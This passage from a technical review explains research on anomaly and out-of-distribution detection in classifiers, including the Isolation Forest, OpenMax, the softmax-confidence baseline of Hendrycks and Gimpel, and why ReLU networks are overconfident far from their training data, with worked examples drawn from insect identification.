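| Support vector data description | it lies outside the smallest sphere around most of the data | 53.8 | 49.7 | 58.3 |

The Isolation Forest performed best overall because irrelevant measurements hurt it less than they did the other strong detectors. Without added irrelevant measurements, three of those detectors slightly outperformed it. Emmott and colleagues recommend the Isolation Forest for general use, and caution that the two lowest-ranked methods may be hard to tune rather than bad.

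This complicates the principle in the team's grant proposal that a system should record as many variables as possible. Colour had helped the insect group spot novel objects, but every measurement unrelated to novelty makes detection harder, and nobody knows in advance which measurements will matter for an unforeseen object.

The choice of dataset also explained far more of the variation in AUROC than the choice of detector. Someone could have promoted a particular detector by choosing four datasets that favored it. Emmott and colleagues compared the detectors with a trivial rule that scores each point by its distance from the average of all the data. The Isolation Forest's AUROC was only about 11 percent higher than the rule's in relative terms. Five other detectors beat the rule by 6 to 8 percent, and the two lowest-scoring detectors did worse than the rule.

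These results may not apply to detecting new categories. The detectors in the comparison had to find anomalies in an unlabelled mixture, where a tight cluster of anomalies can look like a normal part of the data. The angle-based detector did best when the anomalies were highly clustered. An insect laboratory can instead train its detector on known insects only, which Dietterich, Fern and colleagues (2016) call the "clean" setting in their workshop slides, *Anomaly Detection*. Fifty specimens of a new species then cannot make each other look normal, because none of them is in the training data.

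### How much data does a detector need?

Many anomaly detectors learn quickly in practice, but it is not obvious why they work at all on data with many measurements per point. In such data nearly every point is far from every other, so in a sense they are all outliers. Estimating how probable each point is would also take a sample that grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

A paper from the Oregon State group in 2016 offered an explanation. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, start from the observation that many detectors in effect count how often the data fall in certain regions, which they call patterns. A pattern might be "longer than 8 millimetres, with legs shorter than 2". They define the frequency of a pattern *h* relative to its size as

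f(h) = P(h) / U(h)

where *P(h)* is the probability that an input falls in the region and *U(h)* is the probability that it would do so if inputs were spread evenly over the space. If a region takes up 10 percent of the space and contains 0.1 percent of the insects, *f(h)* is 0.01. The detector estimates *f* for every pattern from a training sample and flags an input if it falls in any pattern whose estimate is low enough.

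The guarantee allows for a margin of error, *ε*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the detector flags every input that falls in a pattern with *f* at or below a threshold *τ*, and passes every input whose patterns all have *f* above *τ* + *ε*. Inputs in between may go either way. For a finite collection of |*H*| patterns, the smallest of which takes up a share *U_min* of the space, a sufficient number of training examples is

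N ≥ (2 / (ε² U_min²)) × ln(2|H| / δ)

This comes to about 8,500 examples for 1,000 patterns that each take up at least 10 percent of the space, with a margin of 0.5 and a 5 percent chance of failure. For a million patterns it comes to only about 14,000, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns.

The Isolation Forest uses box-shaped regions, and there are infinitely many possible boxes. For infinite collections, Siddiqui and colleagues replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, a standard measure of a collection's complexity. The VC dimension of boxes is twice the number of measurements per data point, so the sample needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

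However, the theorem's guarantee covers rare patterns, not aliens. A stonefly from a category absent from training may have the proportions of a known genus and so match no rare pattern, in which case the detector can miss it without violating the guarantee. In 2018, Liu and colleagues provided the first guarantee about the share of aliens detected.

Siddiqui and colleagues also measured how detection improves with more data. They used three datasets with 9 to 50 measurements per point, training samples of 16 to about 33,000 points, and three ways of scoring the same random boxes. In all cases the AUROC was close to its final value by about 1,000 points, even with 50 measurements per point. Dietterich and colleagues' workshop slides give a range of 500 to 2,000 examples for many detectors.

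Kumar's profile adds that performance then begins to decline, which the team found even more surprising. The published paper more cautiously reports a steady decline in "at least two cases" and says that rising curves are much more common. The clearest decline was on Shuttle, one of the three datasets, when each point's score was the average of *f* over all the boxes containing it.

Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between what the detector measures and what the user means by an anomaly. More data makes the estimates of rarity more precise, but if the rarest points are not the ones the user is looking for, a precise ranking by rarity can be worse than a rough one. The same mismatch may explain why, on another dataset, boxes made with a single cut worked better than boxes made with up to ten. So if a laboratory's detector performs poorly, more photographs of known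 insects may not fix it.

### The letter test

In his presidential address, Dietterich reported a direct comparison between the Isolation Forest and conformal prediction. The data came from a public collection of capital letters in various fonts, each described by 16 numbers. The team trained an Isolation Forest on the letters A and B, then tested how well it could distinguish new As and Bs from the letters C to Z.

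The Isolation Forest detector did better than conformal prediction, whose result lay below and to the right of the detector's ROC curve. At the same false alarm rate, the detector caught more of the novel letters. The comparison covers only one setting of conformal prediction, but it agrees with the team's other test.

The detector was still far from usable, and Dietterich wrote that there was "a lot of room for improvement". To miss fewer than 5 percent of the novel letters, it had to reject 50 percent of the As and Bs. At those rates, in a sample of 1,000 specimens that included 200 foreign objects, up to 10 foreign objects would be counted as insects, and the expert would have to identify 400 known insects by hand.

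The letter dataset may have been an unlucky choice. Emmott and colleagues advise against using it for anomaly detection, because on 63 percent of the tests they built from it, no detector had an AUROC clearly better than chance. But they had deliberately divided the letters into two groups that were hard to tell apart, whereas Dietterich's team compared two letters with all the others. The 50 percent figure shows that a high detection rate can involve a serious trade-off, but it is weak evidence of how large that trade-off would be for insects or street scenes.

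### OpenMax

The letters came with a ready-made list of 16 measurements, but photographs have no such list, and by 2015 most vision systems were deep networks that learned their own measurements. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used a network's internal numbers to add "unknown" to its possible answers. They called the method OpenMax, after softmax, the standard function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities that add up to one.

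Just before the softmax step, a network has one score for each known category, a list that Bendale and Boult call the activation vector. They noticed that the pattern of these scores is informative. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also produces high scores for other sharks, moderate scores for large fish, and almost nothing for baseballs. OpenMax checks whether a new image has the pattern typical of its highest-scoring categories.

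1. For each category, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the average of each of its top few categories, and use the fitted curves to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier for that category.
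4. Reduce each top category's score according to that probability, and give the amount removed to "unknown".
5. Convert all the scores, including the new one, into probabilities.

According to *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), the system's final rule is to reject the image if "unknown" ranks first or if the highest probability is below a set threshold.

If a network with three categories gives an image scores of 10, 3 and 1, softmax assigns the first category a probability of 99.9 percent. If the image lies so far from that category's average that OpenMax removes 80 percent of the category's score, the first category keeps 2 points and "unknown" gets the other 8. "Unknown" then has a probability of 99 percent.

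OpenMax works well against "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns made to get a high score for one category. Such an image may score high for "baseball", for example, but its scores for related categories usually form an unnatural pattern. The test combined photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with thousands of fooling images and images from unknown categories. OpenMax did better on it than a network that simply rejected answers with a low softmax probability.

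OpenMax assumes that images from unknown categories lie far from the average of the category they resemble. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that this can fail for close relatives of a known category. A shark species missing from the training data, for example, may produce nearly the same pattern as a known one, so they keep the threshold on low probabilities as a second check. They also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof doesn't help with the unknown shark because it lies close to known data.

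### Estimating the error rate without labels

Alongside OpenMax, Dietterich cited *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), by Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. Their method uses unsupervised risk estimation, the approach that Amodei and colleagues were hopeful about. It estimates one error rate for a whole set of unlabelled inputs, so it can show a laboratory that its classifier has stopped working but cannot pick out an individual input such as a twig.

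Estimating an error rate without knowing the true labels requires assumptions, because the labels could be anything. Steinhardt and Liang assume that the input provides three separate views of the same thing, and that the views are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. They do not assume that the new data resemble the training data.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three programs each decide whether an insect is a stonefly or a mayfly, one from the head, one from the wings and one from the legs. Each is equally accurate on both kinds of insect, and their mistakes are independent. For each pair, take the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, and call it *e*. If *a* stands for a program's accuracy minus its error rate, then *e₁₂* = *a₁a₂*, and likewise for the other pairs. Three equations are enough to find three unknowns:

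a₁² = e₁₂ × e₁₃ / e₂₃

If the head and wing programs agree on 74 percent of insects, the head and leg programs on 66 percent, and the wing and leg programs on 62 percent, the values of *e* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the head program is right more often than wrong, *a₁* is then 0.8 and the program's accuracy is 90 percent, a result that requires no labeled insects.

The weak point is the assumption that the three programs make errors independently. If the camera lens fogs up, all three may make the same mistakes on the same insects. They would then agree more often than independent programs would, and the estimated error rate would be too low. The equations also require every specimen to be either a stonefly or a mayfly, so they don't apply to a tray that also contains twigs.

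## Can a network's own confidence reveal its errors and unfamiliar inputs?

The probability that a neural network classifier gives to its top category is a ready-made candidate for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. Earlier results gave little reason to expect much from it. The Oregon State group had tried rejecting low-confidence answers on the stream insects, with poor results, and OpenMax had beaten a similar rule. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the top probability systematically on images, text and speech. It ranked inputs much better than the earlier results suggested, though it did poorly on some unfamiliar inputs that closely resembled the training data.

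### The softmax

The last layer of a network produces one score for each category, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax turns the logits *z₁, ..., z_k* into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(z_k))

Suppose a network with three categories gives a photograph a logit of 2 for stonefly, 1 for mayfly and 0 for caddisfly. Softmax exponentiates these to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability.

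If all three logits triple, to 6, 3 and 0, the exponentials become 403.4, 20.1 and 1, and the top probability rises to 0.95. The categories are still in the same order, but a user would now take the answer as nearly certain. Hendrycks and Gimpel say softmax probabilities are so often high because the exponential grows this fast. Small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot, and the categories rarely get equal probabilities, even when the input belongs to none of them.

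The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so the network can still confidently classify a twig as one of the three insects when all three logits are low, if one is slightly higher than the others.

### A poor measure of confidence, a useful ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a network's top probability is a poor measure of how likely an answer is to be right, but that it tends to be lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than for right answers. It can therefore be misleading about a single input and still be useful for ranking many inputs, a distinction on which the rest of their paper depends.

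Their most striking example is a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave it images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is a random draw from a bell curve. The classifier had to name a digit, and its mean top probability was 91 percent. Yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90 percent, meaning that if one noise image and one real digit were picked at random, the digit would score higher about nine times out of ten. A score of 91 percent might therefore look suspicious to someone who knew how high real digits usually score, even though it seems trustworthy at face value.

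A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with a probability of 80 percent are correct. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, use a simple example to show that uncalibrated probabilities can still rank right answers above wrong ones. In their example, a model's top probability is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. The model is miscalibrated because its answers are always correct at 0.9 and never correct at 0.8, but a cut-off at 0.85 separates right from wrong perfectly.

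The example also shows what a user loses without calibration. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. A user who believed the model's probabilities would set the cut-off at two thirds, accept every answer and lose 2 points on each mistake. Finding the better cut-off requires some inputs with known correct answers.

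Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat-tuned language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were consistently too high. More accurate models were no better calibrated, but their probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC for this task was 52 percent for the least accurate model, barely above chance, and 86 percent for the most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo. The models' scores improved substantially when they declined to answer questions on which their confidence fell below a cut-off, set using 20 labelled questions.

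*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), however, reports that large language models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Plaut and colleagues note that this result applies to models before they are tuned for chat, and conclude that the tuning distorts the models' information about uncertainty without erasing it.

### The procedure

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simple method that required no second model or threshold. They trained a classifier in the usual way, ran it on test inputs, and recorded the top probability for each. To study misclassification detection, they measured how well this probability separated the inputs the classifier got right from those it got wrong. For OOD detection, they compared inputs from the classifier's own test set with inputs from other sources.

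The top probability ignores how the rest is distributed. A photograph with probabilities of 50 and 50 percent for two genera gets the same score as one with 50 percent for one genus and the other half spread thinly over twenty. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the whole distribution is from an even split. In one case in the first version of their paper, this score was clearly better at telling noise from small photographs, with an AUROC of 93 percent against 84. In the final version, they report only that the two scores gave highly correlated results.

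Rounding can also distort the softmax score. If one category's logit is 20 above its only rival's, the top probability is about two parts in a billion below 1, and the usual 32-bit number format rounds it to exactly 1. A lead of 25 also gives exactly 1, so the score cannot rank the two inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* measured the effect for a modern, very accurate image network. The AUROC for detecting the network's mistakes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was 86 percent with 32-bit numbers and 95 percent with 64-bit numbers. Some of the softmax score's bad results may therefore be due to rounding.

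### Precision and base rates

Besides AUROC, Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. As the threshold loosens, recall rises and precision usually falls. The curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and the wrong ones rank first and fourth when the answers are sorted by top probability, lowest first. Flagging the first answer catches one mistake with 100 percent precision, while catching both means flagging four answers, with 50 percent precision, so the average precision is 75 percent. The wrong answer has the lower top probability in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 87.5 percent.

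If there are 80 right answers instead of 8, spread over the ranking in the same way, 20 of them come before the second mistake. Catching both mistakes then takes 22 alarms, and precision falls to 9 percent. The AUPR (average precision) falls to about 55 percent only because mistakes are rarer, while the AUROC stays at 87.5 percent.

A random ranking has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positive examples, which was 20 percent in the first case and about 2.4 percent in the second. An AUPR therefore means little without this base rate. AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive. On the digits, the AUPR for finding right answers is 100 percent to the nearest whole number, but random scores would get 98. AUROC stays the same when the two groups swap roles.

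Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPR is the better measure for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead people when positives are scarce. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPR is better in such cases, and warn that it can favour improvements for subgroups where positives are more common. An insect laboratory would learn different things from the two measures. Precision matters to the expert who has to check every alarm, but precision measured in a test where half the specimens are foreign will not hold when only one in a hundred is.

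### Finding the classifier's mistakes

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested misclassification detection on nine classifiers. All figures are percentages, and the numbers in brackets are the scores for a random ranking.

| Task | Test error | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Mean top probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 categories) | 5.0 | 93 | 43 (5) | 80 |
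| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 89 | 42 (7.3) | 53 |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2.5 | 89 | 35 (2.5) | 77 |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 7.6 | 91 | 45 (7.6) | 62 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7 | 96 | 51 (3.7) | 71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 53 (13) | 69 |

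The AUROC is above 80 percent in every case, across networks of different designs, including a simple linear classifier for the film reviews. This is good evidence that the ranking helps identify mistakes.

The AUPR scores are less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, precision averaged over all levels of recall is 43 percent, so someone checking the flagged photographs would typically find more right answers than wrong ones. That is still more than eight times the precision of checking at random. CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPR in the table despite having one of the lowest AUROCs, because one answer in five is wrong, which makes errors easier to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that any error detector gets a perfect AUPR if the classifier is always wrong, so they ask researchers to report the classifier's accuracy as well.

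High confidence in wrong answers does not by itself prove poor calibration, so the last column is weaker evidence than it looks for their claim that the top probability is a misleading guide to confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave every answer a probability of 98 percent would be wrong 2 percent of the time, and its mean top probability when wrong would be 98 percent. The noise images are much better evidence, since 91 percent is far too high when no answer can be right.

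### Finding foreign inputs

To test OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly trained a classifier on one existing dataset and took unfamiliar inputs from another. For newsgroup posts and Reuters stories, they instead held some of each dataset's own subjects out of training.

| Trained on | Foreign inputs | AUROC | Mean top probability on foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
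| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | other handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | printed characters (notMNIST) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | uniform noise | 99 | 83 |
| Film reviews | product reviews | 95 | 62 |
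| Film reviews | snippets by professional critics | 94 | 63 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 held-out subjects | 75 | 65 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 held-out subjects | 92 | 72 |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95 | 47 |
| Newspaper text | tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newspaper text | weblogs | 61 | 93 |
| Clear speech | speech with eight kinds of background noise | 98–100 | 52–60 |
| Clear speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

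The held-out subjects are the closest match to the stonefly from a genus the network was never taught, because they come from the same source as the training data and differ only in category. Even here the results range widely, from 75 to 95 percent. At 75 percent, a post on an unknown subject looks more familiar than a post on a known one a quarter of the time. The newsgroups may have been so much harder than the Reuters stories because their unknown subjects share much of their vocabulary with the known ones, but Hendrycks and Gimpel do not investigate the reason.

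Detection was also weak on the printed characters in notMNIST, perhaps partly because a printed I or O can look like a 1 or a 0. But Omniglot's characters are handwritten, like the digits, and the AUROC for them was 96 percent. How similar the images look to a person does not seem to predict the result reliably.

The lowest figure, 61 percent for weblogs, may partly reflect words that did not need flagging. The task was to label each word's part of speech, and weblogs use the same parts of speech as newspapers. The detector had to decide for each word whether it came from a weblog, although many of those words could just as easily appear in a newspaper. Hendrycks and Gimpel mark the weblogs as unusually close to the training data. They do not report how often the tagger mislabelled weblog words, which would show how many needed flagging.

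The speech results are the most impressive, and they bear directly on Amodei and colleagues' example of speech recognisers that failed with high confidence on noisy recordings. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed clear recordings with sounds from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. A person could still follow the speakers, but the recogniser's errors more than doubled. Its top probability separated noisy from clear speech almost perfectly.

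To get this result, Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave out the recogniser's special blank label and recalculate the softmax over the remaining labels, because the recogniser gives most moments in a recording the blank label with high confidence and outputs speech sounds only in short bursts. A user who applies the method to a new kind of output may therefore have to find out first which probabilities to look at.

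They also report that every AUROC in these tests differed from chance with high statistical significance. With thousands of test inputs, though, even an AUROC of 61 percent is statistically significant.

The OOD figures also need care because Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the known inputs in one place as all test examples and in another as only the correctly classified ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 test images, but known images make up 33 percent of the comparison with scenes for CIFAR-10 and 27 percent for CIFAR-100. This difference fits the second description, since the CIFAR-100 classifier gets more images wrong. Excluding misclassified images removes many of the known inputs with low top probabilities, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. If the misclassified fifth of the CIFAR-100 test images had ranked no better than chance against the scenes, the AUROC over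 all known images would have been about 82 or 83 percent instead of 91.

The other reason is that the results depend on which network is trained. In the first version of the paper, dated 7 October 2016, the CIFAR-10 network gave Gaussian noise a mean top probability of 98 percent, and the AUROC was 84 percent. For the final version, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a wider network for longer. The mean top probability fell to 77 percent and the AUROC rose to 97 percent, although the network's error rate fell by less than one percentage point. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against scenes also rose, from 80 to 91 percent. A laboratory that retrained its insect classifier could not assume that the old detection figures still applied, even if the classifier's accuracy had barely changed.

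The softmax score did worse in later tests with a wider range of foreign images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found average AUROCs of 89 percent for CIFAR-10, 73 percent for CIFAR-100 and 67 percent for Places365, a large collection of photographs of places. When the threshold was set to catch 95 percent of the foreign images, the score also falsely flagged 35 percent of the known images for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 63 percent for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

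When the top probability is used for both tasks, a low value does not distinguish a blurred input from a foreign one. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest that future work could develop a detector to determine whether a foreign input is "a known-unknown or an unknown-unknown", but they do not define the terms.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector, the abnormality module, to show that the softmax score could be beaten. The module uses information about how well a network can reconstruct its input.

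1. Attach a decoder to the classifier, and train the two together on ordinary examples. The decoder learns to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal numbers.
2. Freeze those parts, so that further training does not change them.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the input and square the differences.
4. Add a small scoring network that makes use of these differences, and train it to tell ordinary training examples from copies with artificial noise or other distortions.

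A network trained on stoneflies should reconstruct a stonefly fairly well and a leaf badly. The scorer learns which patterns of reconstruction error are suspicious, so nobody has to set an error threshold by hand.

For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the scorer with white, pink and brown noise, which are artificial noises that differ in how much low-pitched sound they contain. They then tested it on the recorded background sounds and on Chinese speech. They used a simpler classifier here, which identified the speech sound in the middle of a short stretch of audio.

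| Foreign speech | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, abnormality module |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 75 | 100 |
| Babble | 94 | 100 |
| Car | 70 | 98 |
| Exhibition | 91 | 98 |
| Restaurant | 68 | 95 |
| Subway | 76 | 96 |
| Street | 89 | 98 |
| Train | 80 | 100 |
| Chinese | 79 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 97 |

The softmax score did much worse with this classifier than with the earlier recogniser because noise hardly confused this one. The classifier mislabelled 29.7 percent of the stretches in the ordinary test recordings and 30.4 percent in the distorted ones. Its probabilities therefore hardly changed, and a detector based on them had little basis for telling the two kinds of recording apart.

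The module may not have been solving the right problem. It flagged the noisy recordings almost without fail, but the classifier was nearly as accurate on them as on the clean ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel reply that it may be important to know that an input is foreign even when it does not greatly confuse the network. That is reasonable if a changed environment is itself a warning, as an unfamiliar engine noise would be to a driver, but less convincing if the purpose is to prevent wrong answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* makes a similar objection to much of the later literature, in which the stated goal is to catch a classifier's failures but the tests measure how well detectors spot a change in the data.

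On the digits, the module raised the average AUROC from 93 to 100 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel had trained the scorer on digits that they blurred, rotated or covered with Gaussian noise. One of the five tests used pure Gaussian noise, which was therefore not entirely new to the scorer, but the AUROC also rose from 87 to 100 percent on printed characters, which were new.

### Does training on noise teach a detector about the unknown?

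Most of the detectors described so far assume that only ordinary examples are available to learn from. The abnormality module also learns from abnormal examples that its designers made. If a detector is trained to recognise hiss and then recognises hiss, it has only learned one more category.

The speech test is harder, since the scorer trained on artificial noise and had to detect the sounds of restaurants and trains. But the training and test examples were still both speech with another sound laid over it. Chinese speech is a better test of how the scorer handles inputs its designers had not prepared it for, because the difference is in the language. The module's AUROC there was 90 percent, the lowest of the nine, though still 11 points above the softmax score. The module was not tested on held-out categories, such as the newsgroup subjects where the softmax score was weakest. It might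 miss an unknown stonefly in a sharp photograph, because the image has no noise and a network that reconstructs known stoneflies well might reconstruct this one well too.

Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich added noise to training images and trained a classifier to be unsure about the results. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar inputs. They concluded that training on such noise does not help detect new anomalies when the training data are complex, and that large, varied collections of real images work better. The failure suggests that the abnormality module's success in 2016 depended on the simple data used to test it, which were short stretches of sound and small grey digits. It does not refute the 2016 results, because the module used a different method, with a decoder and a separate scorer.

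Artificial noise is probably best seen as an easy way to teach a detector about one kind of unfamiliar input, damaged versions of familiar ones. These include many real problems, such as images taken through a fogged lens. The 2016 tests did not check whether this training also helps with new categories, which has to be tested case by case.

### The baseline and its followers

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the work as relevant to AI safety. They write that classifiers often "fail silently", and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the importance of estimating when a model is wrong. In that paper, published in June 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that a single method that worked consistently for speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would inspire confidence. Four months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a single method in all of these areas. However, Amodei and colleagues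 also wanted models that could estimate how well they perform on new data, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's method provides only a ranking, which gives no error rate.

The paper apparently did not come out of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Its acknowledgments include NVIDIA (for graphics processors), several colleagues and the reviewers, but no grant from the institute. Hendrycks did the work at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Toulon in April 2017. By 2018 he was publishing with Dietterich. Both helped write *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, and the outlier exposure paper does acknowledge the Future of Life Institute's support.

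Hendrycks and Gimpel offered this simple method as a baseline for others to beat, and they included the abnormality module to show that it could be beaten. They released their code, defined the tasks and measures, and asked that others test new detectors on both images and text. They also told other researchers that they didn't need to match the paper's exact numbers. Anyone could train a network, compute its top probabilities and compare a new method with those. This kept the comparison from going out of date as networks improved, and it took only a few lines of code.

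According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary datasets, and Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by repurposing existing public ones. The survey also credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection", though Amodei and colleagues had already written of "detecting out-of-distribution failures". The first version of the baseline paper referred to out-of-distribution examples in its title but called the task "abnormality and normality detection" in its problem statement.

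Researchers soon followed up on this work. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that builds on the softmax score, and measured its improvement against that score. Pairing one public dataset with another made it easy to report high scores on simple contrasts, such as digits against noise. The harder test of holding back categories from the same source took more care to set up.

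The baseline has lasted longest in misclassification detection, the task that gets less attention. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the more advanced scores it tested consistently outperformed the baseline across medical datasets. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* made a larger comparison and found the softmax score or a close variant at or near the top for ordinary test data and for familiar categories under changed conditions, but not always for new categories. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration, still calls it the simplest and most widely used baseline, and cites a finding that many methods that improve on it for unfamiliar inputs are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) included it as a comparison method for detecting harmful changes in tables of data.

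## Why are networks confident about unfamiliar inputs, and how far have later detectors helped?

The softmax baseline relies on networks being less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. In the 2016 tests, the difference was sometimes small. The digit classifier, for example, gave pure noise a mean top probability of 91 percent. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for a large class of networks, there are always some unfamiliar inputs about which the network is as confident as it is about familiar ones.

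### Confidence far from the data

The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which were standard in image classifiers at the time. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof has four steps.

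1. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*. The inputs *αx* lie on a straight line running outward from zero.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot enter it again. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, each logit equals a fixed slope times *α* plus a constant. The logit with the steepest slope pulls further and further ahead of the others.
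4. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. As the gaps grow without limit, the top probability approaches 1.

This works for almost every starting input unless two categories have identical slopes in the last region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

Suppose a classifier has two categories and one measurement, body length in millimetres. In the outermost region, its logits are 0.5 × length + 1 for stonefly and 0.3 × length + 2 for mayfly, so stonefly leads by 0.2 × length − 1. At 10 millimetres the lead is 1 and the probability of stonefly is 73 percent. The probability rises to 95 percent at 20 millimetres and 99.99 percent at 50. For a twig 100 millimetres long, it is within about six parts in a billion of 1, although the classifier was never trained on anything that size. Rejecting low-confidence answers would therefore not exclude the twig. Dividing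 all the logits by a constant would lower the confidence for this twig, but a longer one would bring it back to the same level.

Images are a special case because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a valid image can be scaled up. To test how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour photographs. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7 percent of the images still got a confidence above 95 percent.

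Radial basis function networks, by contrast, become less confident far from their training data. Each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, and each bump fades with distance. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero, so the categories get nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding a suitably designed extra class can also keep a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% far from the data.

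Hein and colleagues tried to reduce the problem through training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images, which an algorithm had adjusted slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to give these images equal probabilities for all categories. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence on such adjusted noise fell from 100 percent to 11 percent, close to the minimum of 10. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, the AUROC barely changed, from 85.6 percent to 85.2. The theorem therefore explains confidence about inputs that are extreme in some measurement, but not confidence about a photograph with ordinary colours and brightness that shows a genus the network was not trained on.

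### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed an explanation for why the standard detectors work. The layer before the logits contains a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features, each of which tends to be high when the image contains a certain pattern, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features. According to the hypothesis, the detectors work mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new about them.

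In one test, they trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 categories and compared its features for images from those categories and the other four. Training had pulled the known categories outward into six clusters, while most of the new images stayed near the centre of the feature space. With a cut-off of 1, an image from a known category had about ten active features on average, and a new one had about six. Unlike the ten-centimetre twig, then, a typical new object has unusually weak features rather than unusually strong ones.

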